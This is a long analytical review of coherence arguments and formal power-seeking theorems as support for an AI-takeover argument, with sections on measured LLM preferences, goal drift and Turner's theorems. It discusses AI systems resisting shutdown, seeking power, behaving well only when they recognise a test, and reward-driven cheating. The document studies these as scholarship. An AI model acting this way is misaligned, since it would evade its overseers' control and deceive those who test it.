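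Thornley challenges the Completeness axiom most strongly. In his example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar piles would make her prefer that pile. But she may still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and an agent with even one such gap cannot count as an expected-utility maximizer.

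A trader could try to exploit the gap. She owns the egg and a dollar, and he offers her the album for both. She may well accept. He then offers her only the egg in return for the album. If she accepts again, she has the egg she started with and one dollar less.

Her preferences permit both trades but don't require either. Thornley therefore proposes a rule that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. When she took the album, she turned down the egg with the dollar. She likes the egg alone less than that, so she keeps the album.

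Thornley shows that the rule never forces her to act against her own preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the choices ahead. Suppose she turns down X and later has to choose between Y, which she likes less than X, and Z. The rule makes her choose Z. That would go against her preferences only if she liked Z less than Y. But then she would like both less than X, and would have foreseen this and kept X. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they don't apply to her.

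An agent that follows this rule may look from the outside as if its preferences were complete. Once it has taken the album, it acts as though the album were worth at least as much as the egg and the dollar. This weakens Thornley's conclusion as a prediction about any one agent, but much less as a prediction about a group of copies. Suppose one copy owns the egg and a dollar, and a second owns an album. The trader swaps an album of his own for the first copy's egg and dollar, then swaps the egg for the second copy's album. Together the copies still have one album and one egg, but they have lost the dollar. Neither broke the rule, because neither chose anything worse than an option it had itself turned down. To avoid such losses, the copies would have to share a record of what each had turned down.

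### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

Even where a money pump exists, an agent may do better to risk it than to make itself immune. Thorstad mentions in passing that it may not be obvious that AI systems optimize goals in anything like this sense, and refers readers to Adam Bales. Bales weighs the benefits of immunity to money pumps against the drawbacks and concludes that the drawbacks are plausibly greater.

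One of his examples is a company board that decides by majority vote. Bob ranks the options X, Y, Z, Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, and Alice ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The board therefore has circular preferences, like the victim of the money pump, yet companies run by voting boards survive in highly competitive markets. Either nobody exploits the cycle in practice, or voting has advantages that make up for it.

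To exploit an agent's inconsistent preferences, someone has to know them, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. People usually take advantage of each other through fraud, threats or better knowledge of investments, and even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against these. Being consistent also takes effort that the agent could put into understanding finance better, and computing exact expected utilities over a detailed model of the world is intractable.

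An AI system with circular preferences may also have reason to leave them in place when it helps to design its successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor would have to lack one of these preferences, and it might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to get A in place of C, which the original system would regard as paying to make things worse.

Bales also doubts that there is a real money pump for continuity. Someone who violates that axiom might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of a dreadful outcome, and another penny to avoid a risk a million times smaller. This may be odd, but she reduces her risk each time she pays and never suffers a guaranteed loss.

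His points about rare exploiters apply less well to an AI model that millions of people use. If one user finds a cycle in its preferences, others can repeat the trick on every copy, and the developer will soon want to fix it. But fixing one cycle falls far short of making all of the model's preferences consistent. Bales allows for this limited pressure, and thinks AI systems may come to approximate expected-utility maximizers, mostly in situations that are common or carry a serious risk of exploitation. Even then, predicting their behavior would require some idea of what they value, for the reason Shah gives.

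### Pressure from reform, training and use

Grace grants that coherence rules out no behavior, but she thinks logical possibility is the wrong test, because coherence arguments can still matter by making some kinds of behavior more likely than others. She describes three ways this could happen: an agent might notice that its preferences conflict and revise them, its makers might select for consistency, or consistent agents might outcompete inconsistent ones.

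In her view, an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can rationalize its behavior. She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the dispute. Similarly, an assistant might buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to $7 for morning classes, then save $1 by giving up everything except evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it first had for $5. An observer could say that it wanted that exact sequence. But if it just wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change.

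Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average. For example, an agent that values a red ball at anywhere between 10 and 15 blue ones will more likely settle on 12, and so waste fewer balls, than acquire a taste for an elaborate sequence of purchases. But she notes that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. It may not apply at all to a system that has nothing like preferences to begin with. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

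Another reply concerns when it is useful to describe a system as a maximizer. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it overlooks a connection between coherence and goals. The utility function for the twitching robot predicts nothing, because one must already know every twitch to write it down. If a short description of a system's preferences lets us predict its behavior in new situations, the system will probably also seem goal-directed. This test is close to Carlsmith's predictive standard for agentic planning, so it does little to show that capable systems will meet that standard.

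Training may give a better reason to expect coherent goals. Developers who want a system to finish long tasks reward it for results, and a system that keeps undoing its own work gets poor results. Suppose a system has a 1% chance at each step of switching to another aim and so failing its task. It will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If the chance per step is 0.1%, it will finish that task about 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about 37% of the time. To keep the same success rate on a task ten times as long, a system needs aims that are about ten times as stable. Training for longer tasks therefore selects for systems that keep their aims longer, whether or not anyone accepts the axioms.

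This argument is much more convincing than the one from exploitation, but it only favors aims that last as long as the task. A system that pursues one project for a month, then forgets it and starts another with entirely different priorities, would still do well in training. Real systems can also recover from lapses, for instance by rereading their instructions, so their aims can be less stable.

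Some writers think the selection would go much further. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) describes a scenario in which someone opens a sealed box of AI systems after a long time and finds intellectual progress like that of human civilization over centuries. The essay argues that the box either needed ruthless agents that care only about outcomes or created them as it ran, because over such a long time the effects of learning from human text would fade and selection for results would take over. But humans made centuries of progress with mixed motives, rivalries and much wasted effort. The scenario also includes nobody who might notice a change in the systems and correct it.

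*Foom and doom 2* discusses a related claim, the internal competition argument, on which an AI system that starts with mixed motives comes to care only about outcomes as it reflects on those motives. This might happen because wanting to reach some future state gives a system a reason to protect that desire, whereas being unwilling to lie today may give it no reason to care whether it will be unwilling next year. But a system that values being honest and foresees that it might stop could protect its honesty for the same reason it protects its goals. Which motive would win depends on the particular system, so the argument describes one way pure consequentialism could arise but gives little reason to think it usually does.

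### How much consistency the six premises need

Carlsmith set out to avoid relying on utility maximization, and he names Shah's 2018 work among the objections he wanted to take into account. None of his premises fails just because the coherence argument fails. But they still assume that an agent's aims are somewhat stable, and some assume much more stability than others.

| Premise | Stability of aims over time | Agreement between copies |
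|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (feasibility, incentives) | As long as the tasks people would pay for | None |
| 3 (difficulty of building safe systems) | As long as one attempt to gain power, or from testing into deployment if the system hides its aims | None |
| 4 (more than $1 trillion of damage) | As long as each harmful episode | Similar tendencies, if many small episodes cause the damage |
| 5 (permanent disempowerment) | Until humans can no longer recover, unless later aims also favor keeping power | Enough that copies do not undo each other's gains |
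| 6 (existential catastrophe) | None beyond premise 5 | None beyond premise 5 |

All of this is far less than what *Contra "Strong Coherence"* calls strong coherence, which is roughly maximizing a single fixed utility function over states of the world. The post considers it unlikely, but describes itself as low-confidence speculation. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a skeptical essay, bases its standard of goal-directedness on internal coherence and behavioral flexibility. A weaker standard like this matches the table better than anything in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

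The training argument supports the first two rows fairly directly. It also supports part of premise 3, because a system that can keep an aim through a month of work can keep one through an attempt to get a password. To conceal its aims in testing, a system must also have the same aims there as in use. It doesn't have to remember them, since copies with the same weights start with the same tendencies, but those tendencies may produce different aims in situations that look different to the model.

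Premise 4 could be true even if the AI systems involved had unrelated purposes, as long as they were all ready to take what they needed. For example, 100,000 episodes that each did $10 million of damage would reach the $1 trillion threshold, and each episode could involve a system with a different purpose.

Short-lived aims are much less likely to lead to permanent control. A system might gain control of some important infrastructure and then move on to other tasks. If at each change of task there is a 10% chance that it no longer has any use for that control and gives it up, the chance that it still has control after 20 changes is only 12%. Copies of the system with conflicting aims could also work against one another, and people could exploit those conflicts.

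Premise 5 could hold even without stable goals. Power is useful for many purposes, so a system's next aim may give it a reason to keep the power it gained for the last one. Copies that disagree about everything else may all want the same servers. The argument would then rely on instrumental convergence, where older arguments relied on a fixed goal. Instrumental convergence would have to hold for nearly every aim the systems take up, since people could recover control during any period when the systems had no interest in keeping it.

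Anyone who found premise 5 probable because they thought a superintelligent agent *must* maximize something should therefore lower their estimate. But the arguments from Shah, Thornley and Bales don't weaken another reason for finding it probable, which is that developers are training systems to pursue results over ever longer periods. The strength of that reason depends on how far aims carry over from one task or copy to the next, and we can find that out only by measuring actual systems.

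## How coherent current AI systems are

Researchers have measured the coherence of language models in several ways. Some check whether a model's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. Others check how hard it works at an assigned goal, whether it fails in the same way each time it repeats a task, or whether it keeps to its goal throughout a long task. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and the six premises don't depend on all of them equally.

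### Choices between pairs of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Each model had to say which of the two it preferred. The researchers asked repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and looked for a utility function that would predict the answers. In their version, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that a model picks x over y is

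Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 2, a coffee mug has 1, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the parrot about 84% of the time.

The larger the model, the better such a function predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one in the money pump. A model that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, so the large models' answers are far from random. Some money pumps could still be possible, since 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million triples and 1% of those is more than 200,000.

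Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, as expected-utility maximization requires. They tended to value a situation according to what it was likely to lead to. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore have some influence on answers outside forced choices, or at least help predict them, but they fail to predict a large share.

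The results on power-seeking are mixed. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI system. Models at all capability levels moderately favored power gained without coercion, but more capable models increasingly disfavored power that required physical force, with some exceptions. Larger models were also less willing to accept a future in which their strongest preferences had changed, though the researchers say this doesn't show that today's models actively resist such changes.

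These results concern what models say about hypothetical outcomes in a single short answer. A model could rank every outcome consistently and never act to bring any of them about. The study also contains a sign of inconsistency over time. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums later closely fit a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose a reward n months away is worth 1/(1 + 0.5n) of its face value. An agent with this curve prefers $100 now to $120 next month, which is worth only $80 to it. But it prefers $120 in 13 months to $100 in 12 months, because these are worth $16 and about $14. If it has the same curve a year later, it will change its mind and take the $100. People tend to discount this way too, which makes long-term plans hard to keep.

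### When the question changes

A forced choice cannot reveal a preferential gap like the one in Thornley's example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, because someone with no preference still has to answer. Averaging over both orders of the options also makes a model that always picks the first one look indifferent. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that high-level findings from Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent.

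Their main experiments tested whether survey answers reveal stable cultural values. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions and changed only the order of the answer scale or whether the model replied with a number or words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between people's answers in different countries. The researchers had turned off most random variation in the models' outputs, so the format almost certainly caused these shifts.

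A model can rank options consistently under one wording and differently, but just as consistently, under another. This undermines claims about *which* values a model holds, such as the estimate by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It is weaker evidence against the finding that large models' choices rarely form cycles.

The models in both studies are now old, but two papers from 2026 suggest the problem has persisted. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a model's answers to different kinds of questions fit a single dollar valuation. For example, a model that values a lamp at $40 should choose the lamp over $30. The paper reports large, statistically significant inconsistencies. It also notes that people are inconsistent, and that testing whether models are worse would require asking both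 the same questions.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers the explanation that a model may have several coherent rankings and use different ones at different times. Suppose half of a model's conversations follow the ranking A, B, C and the other half follow B, C, A. If a researcher asks about each pair in a separate conversation, the answers have a 25% chance of forming a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), although neither ranking contains one. If the split is 80 to 20, the average over many conversations will show the ranking A, B, C, but one conversation in five will follow the other ranking.

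If this explanation is right, cycles are weak evidence that a model lacks goals, because it may have more than one set of goals. An average across conversations would also be a poor guide to practical PS-alignment, since a model that respects people's permission on average could still rank access to a server above permission in a minority of conversations.

### Effort toward an assigned goal

Stated preferences need not affect what a model does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, looked at behavior and asked how much of its ability a model uses when someone gives it a task. They define goal-directedness as

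(actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, even if it did badly. In one task, a model had to choose two simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, to build the tallest possible tower. It could measure the blocks any number of times with a noisy instrument. With five blocks to choose from, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two make about 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 17 cm but averages 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. The researchers estimated each model's ability by testing it on measuring alone, then simulating how well it would do in the full task with measurement errors of the same size.

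The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, scoring so close to 1 that the researchers could not be sure they fell short. These two also scored very high on a task in which 20% of actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted the work. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

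The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. But the score measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a perfectly obedient model could score high. As Everitt and colleagues note, developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score could therefore come from weak pursuit of the assigned goal or strong pursuit of another one, and only the latter would be a problem with the model's objectives in Carlsmith's sense.

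These results are also a poor guide to current systems. The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept making up the environment's responses. Agents like GPT-6 Astra routinely reason this way, and they work on far longer tasks than stacking five blocks.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) varied the environment to test whether an agent's behavior generalized. The agent kept pursuing its goal when the changes left the task equally difficult, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But harder tasks affected its performance, as did irrelevant cues that looked like goals. These results are mixed by Carlsmith's predictive standard. Treating the agent as a planner would predict its behavior well in most of these situations, but an observer would also need to know which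 features of the environment might distract it.

### Consistent and random errors

A system that fails may be pursuing the wrong goal or no consistent goal at all. Suppose designers want a controller to send 100 megawatts to a town, and they measure its error as the average squared distance from 100. The error then splits exactly into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the controller's average output and the target. Variance measures how widely its outputs scatter around that average.

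| Controller | Megawatts sent | Bias² | Variance | Error | Random share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 80 or 100, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

Controllers A and B have the same error, but A shortchanges the town every time, as it would if its objectives favored another town, while B's errors vary randomly. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) call the random share of error "error-incoherence". They measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models by collecting about 30 or more answers to each question in tests of scientific and general knowledge, programming, and attitudes relevant to AI safety.

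The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Since models usually reason longer about harder questions, the researchers also compared different runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median had a substantially larger random share, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but the pattern could also arise because some wrong answers take a longer argument to reach. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected, which is hard to reconcile with a settled desire to keep running.

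The results for model size are weaker. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the random share fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the researchers call the trend noisy. They also trained tiny models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

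A LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, replies that the smallest models were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems with bad goals. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, answers that regularities in toy systems often extrapolate to much larger ones. This has been true of overall error, but it is a big step to infer how a deployed agent fails from how a model imitates a short calculation. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that the relationship between size and random error is complex, and calls only the result about length extremely robust.

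The post also objects that the random share doesn't measure how large the errors are. If controller C's bias² fell from 100 to 1 and its variance from 100 to 9, its random share would rise from 50% to 90% even though it had become much safer. Another controller with a bias² of 100 and a variance of 900 would have the same 90% share but would give the town 10 megawatts too little on average. Sohl-Dickstein maintains that a large random share is reassuring, because any wrong goal would then differ between copies and over time.

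He is right about copies, but the measure shows less about consistency over time, because it compares the results of separate runs. If 1,000 controllers each picked one of ten towns at random and spent a month diverting electricity to it, their errors would look almost entirely random when compared with one another, even though each controller pursued its aim with complete consistency. One of the paper's authors, commenting on the post, agreed that consistency within a single run is a separate kind of coherence that they had not studied. A large random share therefore counts more against premise 5, which needs some agreement between copies, than against premises 3 and 4.

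Sohl-Dickstein says a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it consistently produces an outcome people don't want. This is true of its behavior overall, but if it behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, it would add nothing to the bias researchers measure. Hägele and colleagues also studied only tasks with a known right answer, which they acknowledge leaves out hidden objectives.

Their tasks also involved little reward misspecification, which they worry will become the main source of errors as models improve. The Hugging Face intrusion looks more like this kind of failure, since training had reinforced cheating. The study is therefore least reassuring about the kind of failure that caused the most serious known incident of agents seeking power.

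Hägele and colleagues expect many future failures to resemble industrial accidents, such as a nuclear plant melting down because the AI running it got distracted by French poetry. Such an accident could kill many people, but it would not count toward premise 4, because the AI would not be actively trying to gain power. If failures become more random, the conclusion of the six-premise argument becomes less probable, but the total harm from AI might not fall.

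Random errors may also be easier to remove than consistent ones. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over several runs, the variance fell in proportion to the number of runs, but the bias stayed the same. Averaging ten runs of controller B would cut its variance from 100 to 10. An agent that has already deleted a file cannot average that action with other attempts, though it might check its plan before acting. Another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the random share combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If some of those remedies are easy to apply, developers will adopt them to make their products more reliable, which will also make systems with bad objectives more reliable.

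### Keeping a goal through a long task

The experiments closest to what premises 3 to 5 require follow an agent as it works. *Technical Report* (2025) tested language model agents for *goal drift*, the tendency to move away from an assigned goal when the environment offers competing ones, or after pursuing another goal as a means. All the agents drifted more in long tasks that required them to adapt, and when something in the environment pressured them to change course. This seems to happen partly because agents repeat patterns from earlier in their records more often as those records grow.

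By March 2026 this no longer described the newest agents well. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put agents in charge of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation and told them to maximize profits. Recent agents mostly kept to that goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted the same way and did not return to the original goal.

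This matters for groups of agents that hand work to one another or read each other's messages, as OpenAI's did in July. A change of aim in one agent could spread to others that would never have drifted by themselves. It could also make their aims more alike, and premise 5 requires some such agreement. Drift can also lead toward power. *Inherited Goal Drift* warns that an agent may mistake an instrumental goal for its main one, so an agent that acquired passwords to finish a job might go on acquiring them after the job was done.

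According to the same paper, agents' inability to hold a goal over long contexts currently reduces the risk of deception. As agents get better at resisting drift, they become more useful and this protection weakens. How much it weakens depends on whether unintended aims last as long as assigned ones. In the trading simulation, the agent could refer to its goal at any time because the goal was in its instructions. An aim absent from the instructions would have to persist in the model's weights or its own notes, and the simulation did not test how long it would last.

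## What counts as power in the formal theorems

If AI systems' aims differ between copies and between tasks, premise 5 depends on power being useful for nearly all of those aims. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give a claim like this a mathematical basis. They proved that in certain simple worlds, an agent with any of most possible goals does best by keeping its options open and avoiding shutdown. How much this supports the six-premise argument depends on what they mean by "power" and "most".

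### States, rewards and patience

Their model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent that makes one choice after another. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, and the agent knows which. At each step the agent picks an action that leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function R assigns every state s a reward R(s), a number the agent receives whenever it is in s. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

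The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, represents the agent's patience. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ^k of its face value, so a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth 0.35 if γ is 0.9 but only 0.001 if γ is 0.5. V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total that any policy can collect from s, and a policy that collects this much from every state is optimal. Power is then defined as

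Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. For example, an agent that receives 1 at every step, with γ at 0.9, collects a total of 10. Without the first reward this is 9, and the fraction is 1/9, so the result is 1. In words, Power is the average reward per step an agent could expect from now on if someone picked its goal at random and it then pursued that goal perfectly.

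Suppose a robot can either shut down or walk to a hub. From the hub it can enter room A or room B, where it then stays permanently. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that has shut down has no choices left, so its Power is the average of one random number, 1/2. A robot at the hub can pick the better room, so its Power is the average of the larger of two random numbers, 2/3. Turner and colleagues count one action as seeking more power than another if it leads to states with more Power on average, so walking to the hub seeks more power than shutting down.

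This is much broader than Carlsmith's notion. The robot makes no special effort and takes nothing from anyone, since the model contains nobody else. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek Power would disempower others.

Under the definition, an agent's power also includes everything it could achieve by acting perfectly. The paper gives the example that some policy has the reader buying the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win. An appendix therefore offers a variant based on the best policy the agent knows about. In its example, five end states are available, but two are almost impossible to find. If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2, one that can find three of the end states has 3/4, and one that can find all five has 5/6.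 Under this variant, an agent can gain power just by learning how its world works.

### What "most reward functions" means

Power depends on which reward functions one averages over. If every reward function in the average rewards only shutdown, shutdown has the highest Power. To avoid relying on one choice of reward functions, Turner and colleagues consider every way of shuffling a reward function's values among the states. They say that "most" reward functions favor one action over another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many shufflings favor the first action as favor the second.

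For the robot, suppose the three end states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, and the robot is so patient that rewards along the way hardly matter. There are six ways to assign the numbers:

| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Go to the hub |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Go to the hub |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Go to the hub |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Go to the hub |

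The hub is best in four of the six rows. The proof works by swapping rewards. In any row where shutdown is best, exchanging its reward with room A's makes the hub best. Different rows stay different after the exchange, so the hub is best in at least as many rows as shutdown. Exchanging shutdown's reward with room B's produces another set of rows where the hub is best, which is why it is best in twice as many rows as shutdown.

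In larger worlds, the theorem requires the futures available after one action to contain a *copy* of those available after the other, meaning the same pattern of possible visits but to different states. The action with the larger set of futures then tends to be optimal. The count also depends on γ, which sets how much later rewards matter. If γ is close to 0, the robot's choice depends only on the reward of the next state. The hub and shutdown are one state each, so each is optimal half the time.

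The broadest result is that agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future tend not to stay forever in any given state if there are at least two others where they could stay. This is as true of room A as of shutdown, since four of the six rows also favor ending up somewhere other than room A. Shutdown differs only in cutting the agent off from every alternative. In the video game Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions therefore favor avoiding the ghost, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

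### Turner's correction

Power measures how well an agent can do, so the claim that agents seek Power may seem true by definition. An early version of the work came close to this circularity. In the follow-up post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner credited Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy with noticing a problem in how he had interpreted his last theorem. He conceded that one relationship he had shown between power and instrumental convergence was "a bit tautological".

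The theorem linked how much a possible future contributes to Power with how likely that future is to be optimal. But the contribution is itself a product:

contribution to Power = chance of being optimal × average reward when optimal

Suppose a future's average reward when it is optimal always lies between 1/2 and 1. A future that contributes four times as much as another must then be at least twice as likely to be optimal. This result is not very useful, because nobody can work out the contributions without already knowing how likely each future is to be optimal.

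Turner softened the claims in his earlier post, limited some of them to extremely patient agents, and said he would look for a better theorem. He also gave an example, suggested by Shah, in which the natural version of the claim is false. A student can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career and still lets her attend college afterward. Trade school gives her more power because it keeps all three careers open. But if each career is equally likely to suit her best, there is a two-in-three chance that she should go straight to college, because trade school would only delay her.

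The later version of the paper includes a world with this structure, where the two Power values are 3/4 and 2/3 but the chances that the corresponding actions are optimal are 1/3 and 2/3. The paper also derives its claims about Power separately from its claims about optimal actions, using symmetries in the environment for both. That removes the circularity but leaves no general theorem that agents head for the states with the most power, because a powerful state can be too far out of the way.

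### Reversible moves, loops and chance

The conditions of the theorems exclude many ordinary situations. For example, Power hardly differs between states when the agent can move back and forth between them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each of two states is one step from the other, their Power differs by at most 1 − γ. If γ is 0.99, picking up a tool that the agent could put down again changes its Power by at most 0.01. The theory is therefore most informative about irreversible choices, such as shutdown, and much less informative about the gradual accumulation of things an agent could give back.

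Loops can also prevent the theorems from applying. Suppose that instead of shutting down, the robot can enter a routine that cycles through three states forever. A building with a thousand rooms to stay in contains no copy of that routine unless it has a three-state loop. Staying in the building might still be better for most goals, but the theorems can't be used to show it.

The definitions allow for chance, but copies must match exactly, including their probabilities. A door that leads to one of two rooms with equal probability is not a copy of a door with odds of 51 to 49. Turner and colleagues concede that irregular randomness makes their symmetry requirement hard to satisfy, and they hope later results will cover "almost similar" sets of futures. They also note that in most real tasks the agent sees only part of the world, whereas their agents see everything.

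### Dreamland

Thorstad tests the theorems by changing the model of shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move between freely but can never leave. In each state, the agent carries out a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

Suppose Dreamland has ten states. The robot now has 12 places to end up, ten in Dreamland and two in the rooms. If each place has a different reward, the best one is in Dreamland for 10 out of every 12 ways of assigning the rewards. The Power of entering Dreamland is 10/11, compared with 2/3 for the hub, so entering Dreamland is now the power-seeking choice, even though the robot will count sheep there forever.

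Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If agents would tend to enter Dreamland, developers could avoid the danger by offering it to them, so the threat isn't *durable*. If a sophisticated agent would instead recognize that one kind of sheep-counting is much like another, the number of states is little help in predicting what it will choose, including whether it will avoid ordinary shutdown.

One reply is that Dreamland is not just shutdown under another name, because the agent can still choose what to do there. An agent that cared which sheep it counted really would have more options in Dreamland than in two rooms. But hardly any goal that people worry about depends on which sheep an AI system counts, and the theorem gives this difference as much weight as the difference between the rooms. The result therefore depends on how the modeler divides the world into states:

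| How the modeler divides the world | End states without the hub | End states through the hub | Share of cases that favor the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms A and B count as one state | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The original example | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Shutdown becomes a ten-state Dreamland | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| Each room has 50 places to stand, counted separately | 1 | 100 | 99% |

Rewarding whole histories, as Shah did for his twitching robot, can entirely remove the hub's advantage. Suppose the robot's computer outputs a 0 or a 1 at every step, even after shutdown, when the outputs have no effect. Suppose also that each state includes a record of all outputs so far. After ten more steps, there are 1,024 possible records whether the robot chose shutdown or the hub, so shuffling rewards among those records favors neither choice.

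A defender can answer that states should reflect differences that matter for plausible goals, and that a working AI system can surely bring about more of those differences than one that is switched off. This is probably right, but it is a judgment about goals, and the theorem was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out, results that assume a lot about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to the claim that power is useful across a wide range of goals and environments.

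### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad also objects that the theorems support a different claim from the one the argument depends on, a problem he calls *premise shifting*. The argument depends on agents pursuing power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, but the theorems are about agents avoiding shutdown. He thinks shutdown avoidance matters mostly at a later stage, where it explains why people couldn't switch off a system that was already trying to disempower them.

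Turner and colleagues go further only in conjecturing that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around them. One might defend this by arguing that an agent with more resources has more options, and that people might use any resources it leaves them to take away its options. Thorstad replies that disempowering people could also close off options, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. And an agent may value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

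An agent seeks Power in the formal sense whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales. So it doesn't help to say that the agents seek Power by definition, either.

Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish premise 5, but he may underrate their relevance to premises 3 and 4. If a system resisted shutdown against its designers' wishes because of its objectives, that would already be misaligned power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, even if it sought no other power. But the theorems' model doesn't represent resistance, because shutdown is one of the agent's own actions and the agent avoids it by choosing another. A robot vacuum that keeps cleaning because nobody has told it to stop also avoids shutdown in this sense. To represent a system that disables its off switch, the model would have to include people and the consequences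 for the agent of defying them.

### What shuffled goals reveal about real ones

Even if the modeler has chosen the right states, the theorems compare an agent's goal with shuffled versions of it that the agent doesn't have, and these don't affect what it does. Thorstad calls this the *motivational inertness* of the counting argument. A robot that values shutdown at 10 and the rooms at 5 and 0 will shut down, even though four of the six possible assignments of those values would have sent it to the hub.

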